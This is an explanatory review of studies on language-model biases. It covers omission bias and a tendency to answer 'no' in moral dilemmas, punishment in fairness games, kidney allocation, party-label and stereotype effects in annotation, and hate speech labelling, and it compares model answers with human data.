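The two biases are easy to confuse because answering "no" usually means doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who would have to leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem. In another version, the call hasn't started and the person is already with the roommate, so helping only means staying.

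A researcher can ask about each version in two ways, so that "no" means inaction in one question and action in the other. The fourth question below isn't in the article but completes the set. The last three columns show how three imaginary models would answer:

| Situation | Question | Model that never acts | Model that always says "no" | Model that always helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the meeting to help? | no | no | yes |
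| On the call | Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | yes | no | no |
| With the roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | no | no | no |
| With the roommate | Do you stay rather than go to the meeting? | yes | no | yes |

Real models are less extreme, but the same four questions can separate the biases. Suppose a model answers "no" to them 90%, 50%, 80% and 40% of the time. It says "no" 65% of the time on average, 15 points above an even split. It chooses inaction 90%, 50%, 80% and 60% of the time, which averages 70%, or 20 points above an even split. It chooses to help half the time on average, so it has no overall preference about helping.

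A researcher who asked only whether to leave the meeting and whether to go to it would get "no" 85% of the time. Because "no" means inaction in both questions, the researcher would appear to find a 35-point preference for inaction, but 15 of those points come from a preference for the word "no".

### What people and models chose

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

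Thirteen of the dilemmas described in Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, set the greater good against a moral rule in realistic situations, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a rule. That matters because acting also breaks a rule in many well-known dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. A model that refused to act only in those cases might simply have been following the rule.

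The other nine were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people on these problems.

The second study, with 474 people, tested the effect of wording by rephrasing the dilemmas so that the same choice could be a "yes" or a "no". The models again preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most also leaned towards "no". The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants and notes that GPT-4o did not lean towards "no".

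For the third study, also registered in advance, the researchers adapted everyday dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and gave them to 491 people. Both biases appeared again in the models, but according to Dolan, people showed neither on these dilemmas. If so, the models' preference for inaction in everyday conflicts is a new bias, and the claim that they exaggerate a human bias depends mainly on the more serious dilemmas in the first two studies.

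The figures in 404 Media also suggest that people had little or no omission bias in some questions. In one, about a job that the person hates but that helps many people, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Averaging the two versions would therefore make the models look much more generous than people, although the whole difference came from the version where altruism meant doing nothing.

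### Whether assistant training is the cause

The fourth study compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, the instruction-tuned assistant, and Centaur, which other researchers made by training Llama on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The assistant showed strong omission and "no" biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur did not.

Centaur makes the comparison more convincing. The pretrained version might have avoided the biases only because it could barely interpret the questions, a problem that also affects the evidence on the Knobe effect. But Centaur was trained to predict people's choices in experiments, so it probably could interpret a question about a choice. Its results also suggest that further training alone doesn't cause the biases, and that what the model is trained to imitate matters.

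Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the training had induced the biases because it was based on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This is plausible, since people who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge them one at a time. A rater may find "No, I wouldn't leave the meeting" sensible, and would notice the contradiction only if they also saw the model refuse to stay.

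The evidence is limited to one model family from 2024. Assistants go through several kinds of training, including imitating good replies and learning from people's preferences between replies, and comparing finished versions can't show which kind is responsible. The Knobe effect grew in models from three families after tuning, so assistant training can probably exaggerate more than one kind of moral asymmetry, but this isn't direct evidence about the biases involving inaction or "no".

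### The "no" tendency in newer models

The "no" tendency also appears outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human habit of agreeing with survey questions regardless of their content. It found that models leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

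Huang tested newer models on dilemmas drawn partly from Cheung and colleagues' study. Besides being affected by option order, a model may favor the word "no" itself or tend to reject what the question proposes, and researchers can't distinguish these effects with an ordinary yes-or-no question.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest apparent "no" bias. When "yes" was the first option, the model chose the same course of action 91 percentage points less often if choosing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". The published figures imply that this gap fell to 49 points when "no" came first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the effect of the words themselves, and the remaining 21 points of the larger gap come from a preference for the last option. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting proposals. Extended reasoning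 reduced the 91-point gap by 70 points.

GPT-5.6 Luna had a very different bias. With reasoning turned off, its apparent bias towards "no" was only 8 points, which could be chance. But when the options were labelled A and B instead of "yes" and "no", it favoured the affirmative answer by 42 points. It tended to say that it approved of a course of action when asked whether it approved, and that it opposed the same course when asked whether it opposed it. A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this preference in the yes/no version.

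The "no" tendency therefore varies between language models, so researchers who measured it in one model can't assume that a newer one has it. They also can't conclude that a model is unbiased just because its answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no".

### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test of omission bias, built from 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies on the road in pain. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

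To be consistent, a model that answers "yes" to the first question, ending the deer's suffering, should answer "no" to the second, and a model that answers "no" to the first should answer "yes" to the second. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer alive in one version and lets it die in the other, which the test counts as omission bias. Two "yes" answers count as action bias.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
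|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model that guessed at random would answer "no" to both about a quarter of the time and "yes" to both equally often. The notable result is therefore the imbalance between these two outcomes in most of the models, especially the smaller ones. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both less often. The two Qwen3.5 models, the newest in the table, still did so in 27% and 17% of the dilemmas.

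But the test doesn't fully separate omission bias from the tendency to say "no", because "no" means inaction in both questions. A model that always said "no" would be measured as having an omission bias of 100%, even if it had no preference for inaction. Also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help to distinguish the two.

Lee and colleagues also didn't give the dilemmas to people, so their results show how often models choose inaction twice, but not whether models do so more often than people would.

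The rates are also higher than they would be on a typical set of dilemmas. The researchers took 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection, had a language model rewrite each one in two versions, and kept 657. A model then answered each dilemma from five philosophical viewpoints: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. The researchers selected only the dilemmas where at least one viewpoint consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. The eight models answered "no" twice in about 30% of the selected dilemmas on average, compared with 17% in a random sample of all 657 and 12% of those not selected. Five additional models also had higher rates on the selected dilemmas.

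This selection assumes that a consistent philosophy should favour the same outcome in both versions. Many philosophers would object, because they think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Such a philosopher might answer "no" twice on principle, because the driver shouldn't order a killing but also has no duty to prevent one. When one of the five viewpoints led to two "no" answers, Lee and colleagues didn't count it as a consistent position. They say their measure doesn't imply that acting or refraining is morally better, but calling two "no" answers a bias still takes a side in that debate, at least when the model can give a reason that applies to both versions.

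A study of climate advice offers better evidence that models can prefer inaction without leaning towards "no". *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026) reports that models asked whether to proceed with various plans said "yes" to 70% of those already in place but only 34% of new ones. If the two groups were equally large, the models had no general tendency to say "no", which they did 48% of the time, but they favoured leaving things as they were 68% of the time. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because changing a plan can have downsides. The announcement also doesn't compare the models with people.

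### Asking for principles first

Lee and colleagues also tested whether different prompts could reduce the number of double "no" answers. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering reduced it on average, as did asking it to state a relevant moral principle and then apply it. Prompting the model to give a tentative answer, argue against it and answer again increased the number, as did prompting the model to imagine the opposite version of the dilemma before answering.

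The researchers suggest that models stick with an early preference for inaction and then generate reasons for it. This could explain why prompting models to argue against their first answer didn't help. It explains less well why asking them to imagine the opposite version also failed, since that prompt doesn't require an early answer.

Both helpful prompts made models choose the same outcome in the two versions more often, but they also produced more double "yes" answers, so some of the apparent improvement replaced one inconsistency with another. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same problem without any special prompt. It had the lowest omission bias but the highest action bias, and was less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B.

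### Punishing a slightly unfair split

Models can also be more willing than people to intervene, at least in a game about fairness. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, had people and models watch one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observer gained no points by doing this, so giving up points was a way to enforce fairness at a personal loss.

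The researchers compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, each of which played many times. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30% of the time, o3-mini would punish 83% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95%. The published figures for DeepSeek-V3 are inconsistent.

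People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more when the split was 16 points to 14 than when it was equal, but how much they punished hardly changed as the split became more unequal than that. The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

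The models react more strongly than people do to a slight inequality. This amplifies a human tendency, but it's less clear that the tendency is a bias, because someone can reasonably think that every selfish split deserves punishment. The models are also indifferent to the points they give up, perhaps simply because they have no use for them.

Asking about feelings probably exaggerated the difference too. Before deciding, both people and models had to rate how pleasant or unpleasant their feelings were, and how intense. Both punished less in a further experiment without these ratings. The ratings affected GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models more than they affected people, and affected o3-mini about as much. Going by the published estimates, GPT-3.5 might not have punished more than people if neither had rated their feelings. The results for o3-mini are therefore stronger evidence that models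 punish unfairness more than people do.

Models were also more consistent than people. A program that used the split, the cost and the reported feelings could predict 77% of people's decisions and 88% to 99% of the models'. This consistency could explain the models' sudden jump in punishment, even if many individual people follow a similar rule.

These four models date from 2023 to early 2025. The two trained to reason before answering weighed the cost more like people did, and newer models may well be even closer.

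### Less fault and more lotteries in healthcare

In other experiments, models were more lenient than people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) presents scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. It takes the scenarios and the human answers from an earlier study and tests 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning.

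On average, people rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour itself at 4.42 out of 5, and models rated it at 4.43. Without extended reasoning, models rated the patient as less responsible than people did for the consequences, which were becoming ill and being denied the kidney. With extended reasoning, their ratings for both consequences were close to people's.

The models' ratings also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether the patient was "at fault" for being denied a kidney, models with and without extended reasoning gave considerably lower ratings than people did. People's answers didn't depend on the choice between "fault" and "responsibility" in the same way. A researcher who treats the two words as equivalent in a blame field could therefore get different labels from a model depending on which word the prompt uses.

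Most people gave the kidney to the patient who had done less to cause the illness, while models preferred to choose at random. Extended reasoning either had no effect or strengthened this preference. The models also said it would be unfair to decide based on the patients' behaviour, so their preference for a lottery doesn't look like indecision. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a related study in which models showed much less indecision than people.

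A strict preference for equal treatment could explain both the lotteries and the harsh punishments in the game. If so, it would be misleading to describe models as generally harsher or more forgiving than people, because they would punish a player for taking 16 points out of 30 but ignore a patient's drinking when deciding about a transplant.

Even the healthcare study found one exaggerated effect. When a patient had no access to information about the health risks, the models lowered their ratings of the patient's responsibility more than people did. Many people would consider this fairer, since people can't easily be blamed for risks they couldn't have known about.

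### Feelings that change only the models' ratings

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to short descriptions of conduct and asked seven models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable the conduct was. For example, someone buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. The main set contained 4,678 situations from r/AmItheAsshole that people are likely to disagree about.

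Positive feelings generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in the small model Qwen3 8B, where positive feelings raised ratings by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. It was much weaker in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and positive feelings slightly lowered Gemini's ratings. Contrary to the general pattern, remorse raised the ratings and relief lowered them.

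The researchers found no systematic changes of this kind in people's ratings, so the models weren't exaggerating a human bias, at least on this test. An emotional effect in a model doesn't necessarily come from a similar effect in people, even though much of the text that models learn from expresses emotional judgments.

A changed rating isn't always a mistake, since remorse can be a reason for a milder verdict. A second test partly avoids this problem by using groups of four claims from the ETHICS dataset, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it's reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it's an anniversary, but not because the speaker cheated on him. The test added the same feeling to all four claims in a group, so the feeling gave no obvious reason to rank them differently. In up to 20% of cases, adding it made a model rate the unreasonable claims above the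 reasonable ones.

### Whether less bias means better decisions

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether developers should remove these biases. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, they argue that mental shortcuts often help people reach good enough decisions, and that whether a shortcut is useful depends on the situation. Removing a bias also requires someone to decide what the model should do instead.

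Their example is a self-driving car that is heading towards three pedestrians but could turn and hit one person instead. A car with a bias towards inaction would carry on. Removing the bias wouldn't make the car neutral, because turning and carrying on both reflect a moral choice. Developers who trained it to turn would be building in the view that saving more lives justifies hitting someone who would otherwise have been safe.

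This argument works well for omission bias, because people who have thought carefully about ethics disagree about whether acting and refraining are morally different. Dentella and colleagues also apply their argument to the "no" tendency, where it is much less convincing. It doesn't take a theory of ethics to see that a model shouldn't recommend leaving a meeting when asked whether to stay, and staying when asked whether to leave.

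Consistency also doesn't make a decision good. A model would pass Lee and colleagues' test for omission bias whether it left the deer to suffer in both versions or had it killed in both. At most one of these choices can be right, and the test isn't designed to show which.

As with ratings of intent, the right standard for a model's decisions depends on what the model is used for. A model that is more altruistic than people might give better advice, but it would be a poor substitute for participants in a psychology experiment. A model that matches people could still give bad advice, since people also have omission bias.

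## Party labels, group stereotypes and social desirability in labelling

Models can be biased even when they only report what other people think. A party's name can change how a model labels a statement, and a model asked about a group's moral values may describe a stereotype. To show that models exaggerate a human bias, researchers also have to give people the same task, and many haven't.

### The same statement from different parties

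In 2018, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer tested whether party names affect human labellers. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed every clue to the source. They then added one of four party names, or none, at random. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Ten people labelled the statements as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration and multiculturalism.

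Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement five times, once for each party and once without a name. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a more positive label were when a party was named, so 1 means no effect:

| Party named | People | Models |
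|---|---|---|
| Greens (far left) | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre left) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| People's Party (centre right) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 0.45 | 0.06 |

(Converted from the published regression coefficients.)

Both people and models labelled statements more positively when they saw the Greens' name and more negatively when they saw the Freedom Party's. These effects look much stronger in the models. The names of the two centrist parties had no clear effect on people but did change the models' labels. The published version, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), adds that the effect persisted when the models were told to ignore party labels.

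The size of the difference is less certain than the table suggests. According to Vallejo Vera and Driggers, naming the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points in people and 46 in models. But the 46 points appear to apply to a statement in the middle of the range, which a model would probably have called neutral without a party name. Over all 200 statements, the models' average increase was only 14 points, because a name rarely changes the label of a statement that is clearly for or against immigration. The average increase for people could be about as large. So the experiment shows that models amplify the bias on unclear statements, but not necessarily across a whole collection. The models' response to the Social Democrats' name is a new bias, because people didn't show it, though a test with ten people could have missed a small effect.

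Using the party's name can be reasonable, since a "modern and objective" policy probably means something different to the Greens than to the Freedom Party, and a reader who knows Austrian politics would take that into account. In this experiment, however, the names were assigned at random, so they gave no information about who had written the statement. A researcher who wants to label only what a text says should treat any change in the label caused by the party's name as an error.

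To check whether party names affect a model's labels, researchers could swap the names in a sample of comments and count how many labels change. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal this effect, since the two Llama models gave almost identical labels in all ten runs. The swap would be worthwhile for the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, because about 70% of its comments come from political forums.

The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on newer ones. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested for a related shortcut using 1,265 news articles that experts at the website AllSides had labelled left, centre or right. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on labels like these raised its F1 from 0.50 to 0.72. But the fine-tuned model tended to shift its label for an article to the left if the article was positive about social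 issues such as immigration and abortion, and to the right if it was positive about Trump's presidency.

Chatterjee found no significant effect of this kind in the experts' labels, which suggests that the model introduced a new bias rather than exaggerating a human one. The shifts averaged only about 2% of the distance from one category to the next, but they could be larger in articles that discuss a given topic. Among 335 articles about foreign affairs, a moderate difference in tone moved the label by 11% of that distance. A researcher could not have detected this bias from the model's higher F1.

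### Guessing what Democrats and Republicans think

A model can also exaggerate the differences between groups when a researcher asks it what their members believe. Psychologists explain similar mistakes in people by the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how common a trait is in a group by how well it distinguishes that group from others. For a trait a, a group G and a comparison group H, representativeness is

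R = P(a | G) / P(a | H)

where P(a | G) is the share of group G that has the trait. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair among people of Irish descent. About 10% of them have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so R is at least 5. Red hair therefore comes to mind easily when people think of the Irish, and they overestimate how common it is, although 90% have hair of another colour.

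The same thing can happen with moral values. These invented figures show how important two parties' supporters consider respect for authority:

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | R for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not very important | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Fairly important | 50% | 45% | 1.1 |
| Extremely important | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |

Only 20% of Republicans here call authority extremely important, but that answer distinguishes them best from Democrats. Someone who relies on the heuristic will picture a typical Republican as giving that answer.

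Jeoung and colleagues measured exaggeration with a second formula:

guess about a group = the group's real average + γ × (the group's real average − the other group's real average)

The guess is correct when γ is 0 and places the group too far from the other one when γ is positive. For example, if Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3.5, the guess for Republicans is 4.94 when γ is 0.44 and 6.16 when γ is 1.66.

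For policy positions, the researchers used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale for issues such as government health insurance, and had also said where they thought each party stood. For moral values, the researchers used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory that 919 people had answered about themselves. Six models predicted the answers to both. These are the average values of γ:

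| | Policy positions | Moral values |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | no guesses collected |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |

On policy questions, people exaggerated the differences between the parties, and every model amplified this exaggeration. The amount of exaggeration varied a lot between questions, so the small difference between people and Llama 3 could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini exaggerated much more than people did.

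Some of what looks like exaggeration may be accurate. The survey asked voters about their own views, while people and models guessed where "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" stands, and a party's leaders may hold stronger views than its voters. Comparing people's guesses with models' guesses avoids this problem because both answered the same question. But people who don't know a party's position may choose the middle of the scale, which would make the average human guess more moderate than an informed one.

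Five of the six models exaggerated the parties' differences in moral values, although Llama 2 hardly did. For Republicans, most models overestimated loyalty and authority but were fairly accurate about harm and purity. Nobody had asked people to guess these values, so the results don't show that models exaggerate these differences more than people do.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried to reduce stereotyping in three ways, by explaining the heuristic to the model before the question, by asking for reasons, and by explaining the heuristic after a first answer and asking for a revision. They measured how strongly a party's most distinctive answer, as predicted by the model, set that party apart from the other. For GPT-4 on the policy questions, this measure fell from 115 to between 25 and 33. But for Llama 3 it was 11 without any special prompt, already below the 18 calculated from people's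 real answers, and explaining the heuristic first raised it to 17. The measure can fall just because a model's answers become more varied, so a lower score doesn't prove that its guesses are more accurate.

These were guesses about whole parties, not labels for comments. They would matter most if a prompt stated the commenter's party and the comment left a moral concern unstated. The model might then record a concern for authority because the commenter is a Republican. Leaving the party out of the prompt removes that particular clue.

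### Moral values in 48 countries

Models make similar errors about countries. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compares models' estimates with survey answers from 48 countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. In the survey, 90,802 people rated statements from 1 to 5 on the same six moral foundations as in the Reddit corpus, and the researchers adjusted the results for each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, and ran similar tests with Llama and Gemini models.

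The models tended to overestimate moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care and authority in the West, and underestimated equality and purity in most countries.

To summarise the error for a country, the researchers calculated the distance between the six estimated averages and the six real ones:

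distance = √[Σ (estimate − survey average)²]

The sum covers all six values, so an error of half a point on each gives a distance of about 1.2. The distance was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Squaring removes the sign, so only the individual values show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western countries when the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages. The team also found large errors about non-Western countries when it used data from 63 countries and a different theory, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Cultural Diversity*, a 2026 paper on civic and moral judgments, similarly reports that models' answers about public and social order shifted systematically, particularly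 outside Western cultures.

The survey averages aren't perfect either. Most of the data came from people online, who may be richer, better educated or more connected to the rest of the world than others in their country. People in some countries may also choose high ratings more readily, whatever the question. A model that failed to predict this habit would appear to underestimate those people's moral concern.

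Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people also misjudge other groups' values, and that models can reproduce the same distortions. That is plausible, but the study compared GPT-4o's answers with what people said about themselves, not with their guesses about other countries. So here too, we don't know whether Americans would guess Moroccans' answers better or worse than GPT-4o did.

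The study also doesn't test labelling. A model that underestimates how much Indonesians care about purity could still recognise purity in a comment that calls a marriage sacred, though it might do worse when the comment only implies this. Researchers who compare countries should have people check a sample from each one, because an error rate measured on American comments may not apply elsewhere.

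### Hate speech and its targets

Hate speech allows a more direct test of bias in labelling, because large datasets record both the annotators' backgrounds and the groups under attack. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 136,000 labels that 8,472 people had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Four small models labelled the same posts, with prompts telling them to answer as someone with the original annotator's characteristics, such as a 30-year-old Christian woman.

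For each kind of target, they compared annotators who had a characteristic with those who didn't, and calculated the intensity of the bias:

intensity = (more hateful labels − less hateful labels) / (more hateful labels + less hateful labels)

If women and men label 1,000 posts and disagree about 200, with women giving the more hateful label to 150 of those, the intensity is (150 − 50) / 200, or 0.5. A value of 1 means every disagreement goes the same way. The intensity can be high even if the groups rarely disagree, so the researchers also reported how often the groups disagreed, which is 20% in this example.

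Among people, 900 of the 1,950 combinations of annotator and target showed a significant difference. With Solar, the model that responded most to the assigned identities, only 65 did. In the 36 combinations where both people and Solar showed a difference, the correlation between the intensities was −0.105, close to zero. The other three models gave similar results.

Across all the combinations of annotator group and target group, Solar's biases didn't follow people's, so the model showed a different bias rather than an amplified human one. One combination, reported alone, could suggest amplification. Men labelled posts about gay people as more hateful than other annotators did, with an intensity of 0.74, and Solar showed 0.89 when playing men. But when Solar played Christians, it labelled posts about bisexual people as much less hateful, at −0.84.

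The experiment measures how a model's labels change with the identity it plays. It doesn't test whether the model treats posts about one target more strictly than equally hateful posts about another, which is what many researchers most want to know. A model that missed most hate against Muslims, whatever identity it played, would show no bias on this measure. Solar also wasn't a very good labeller, with an average F1 of 0.53 across the categories.

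Differences between annotator groups can be misleading too. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (2025) examined five collections of offensive language with about 220,000 labels. A model's agreement with people depended more on how difficult the text was and how sensitive the annotator was than on demographic traits such as race. If a model agrees best with women, for instance, the reason may be that the women in that collection flagged more posts.

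The writer's identity can also affect labels. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on labels from language models and found that the classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the models more likely to give tweets in African-American English labels such as "hate" or "offensive". To tell whether the models exaggerated a human bias, the researchers would need the same comparison for classifiers trained on people's labels.

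### Social desirability and harmful labels

People often give survey answers that make them look good, such as understating how much they drink. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for a similar bias in models that label tweets, on the theory that assistant training may favour labels that sound acceptable over correct ones.

Kotte tested Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all with 7 billion parameters, on six tasks: hate speech, offensive language, views on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each task had between 280 and 860 tweets. With a plain prompt, the error rates on the two tasks about harmful language were:

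| Task | Model | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Kotte calls Zephyr's pattern "leniency" and that of the other two models "overcorrection". On abortion, all three models chose "none" too often, which Kotte calls "neutrality bias". They labelled only 28% to 44% of the tweets as opposing abortion, compared with 67.5% in the reference labels.

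Three other prompts didn't reliably fix the errors. One described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm", one described it as a text-classification function without opinions, and one allowed it to reason briefly first. The table shows the share of tweets that each model labelled as opposing abortion or as hateful:

| Prompt | Abortion: Zephyr | Abortion: Mistral | Abortion: Qwen2.5 | Hate: Zephyr | Hate: Mistral | Hate: Qwen2.5 |
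|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Reference labels | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 43.0% |

Reasoning brought Mistral closer to the right share on both tasks but moved Qwen2.5 further from it on abortion. With the plain prompt, Zephyr got the share of hate speech exactly right only because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out.

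Social desirability is only one possible explanation for these errors. If Mistral and Qwen2.5 over-flagged hate speech because of a bias towards answers that look responsible, a prompt about safety should have made them flag more, but all three models flagged less. Zephyr doesn't seem to avoid harmful labels in general, since it missed most of the offensive tweets but labelled almost a quarter of the harmless ones hateful in the hate speech task.

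The models may have used the wrong threshold for a label. The prompts asked for "hate speech" or "non-hate" without defining either, so they didn't specify when an insult counts as hate. On abortion, a model that detects only open opposition would also choose "none" too often, even if it had no bias towards neutral answers. None of the four prompts included detailed definitions, although such definitions considerably improved the detection of moral demands in German texts. Kotte's results therefore show that general instructions about safety or neutrality are a poor remedy, but they leave open whether other prompts could help.

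Kotte compared the models only with reference labels, so this result also shows model error without a comparison to individual annotators, who might hesitate over the same labels. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and larger or newer models may make different mistakes.

To test for social desirability bias, a researcher can define a category in detail and have the model apply it under two names, such as "hate speech" and "category 1". If the model uses the category more often under the neutral name, it was probably avoiding the harsh one. The test should also include a harmless category with the same two names, because models can choose one name more often than another for reasons unrelated to how harsh it sounds.

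## Same verdicts, different moral reasons

An 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sister to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her, because customers had to ask staff to unlock it. The sister refused, told her to do it herself, and later asked r/AmItheAsshole for a verdict. The top comment and GPT-3.5's output both gave the verdict YTA ("you're the asshole"). The commenter thought it was reckless to teach the 18-year-old a lesson in confidence when her whole life was at stake. GPT-3.5's output based the verdict on the poster's lack of empathy for her sister's anxiety and didn't mention what the medicine was for.

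Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) give this example in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*. A test that compared only verdicts would count it as agreement, even though GPT-3.5 gives the wrong reason why people blamed the poster.

### 1,618 dilemmas and 60 values

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared both verdicts and reasons. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with the direct replies that said YTA or NTA. GPT-4o mini rewrote each post without the forum's vocabulary. The researchers then asked the model three times whether each rewrite seemed to come from the forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never identified as forum posts. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma.

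The rewriting was meant to stop models from relying on memory or siding with the narrator, and it seems to have reduced the siding. On the original posts, models matched commenters much less well when over 90% condemned the poster than when over 90% supported the poster. After rewriting, this difference almost disappeared. But the models judged the rewrites while the commenters had judged the originals, and rewording a post can change a verdict. In a check with 100 people, readers of both versions mostly agreed on basic facts, such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about.

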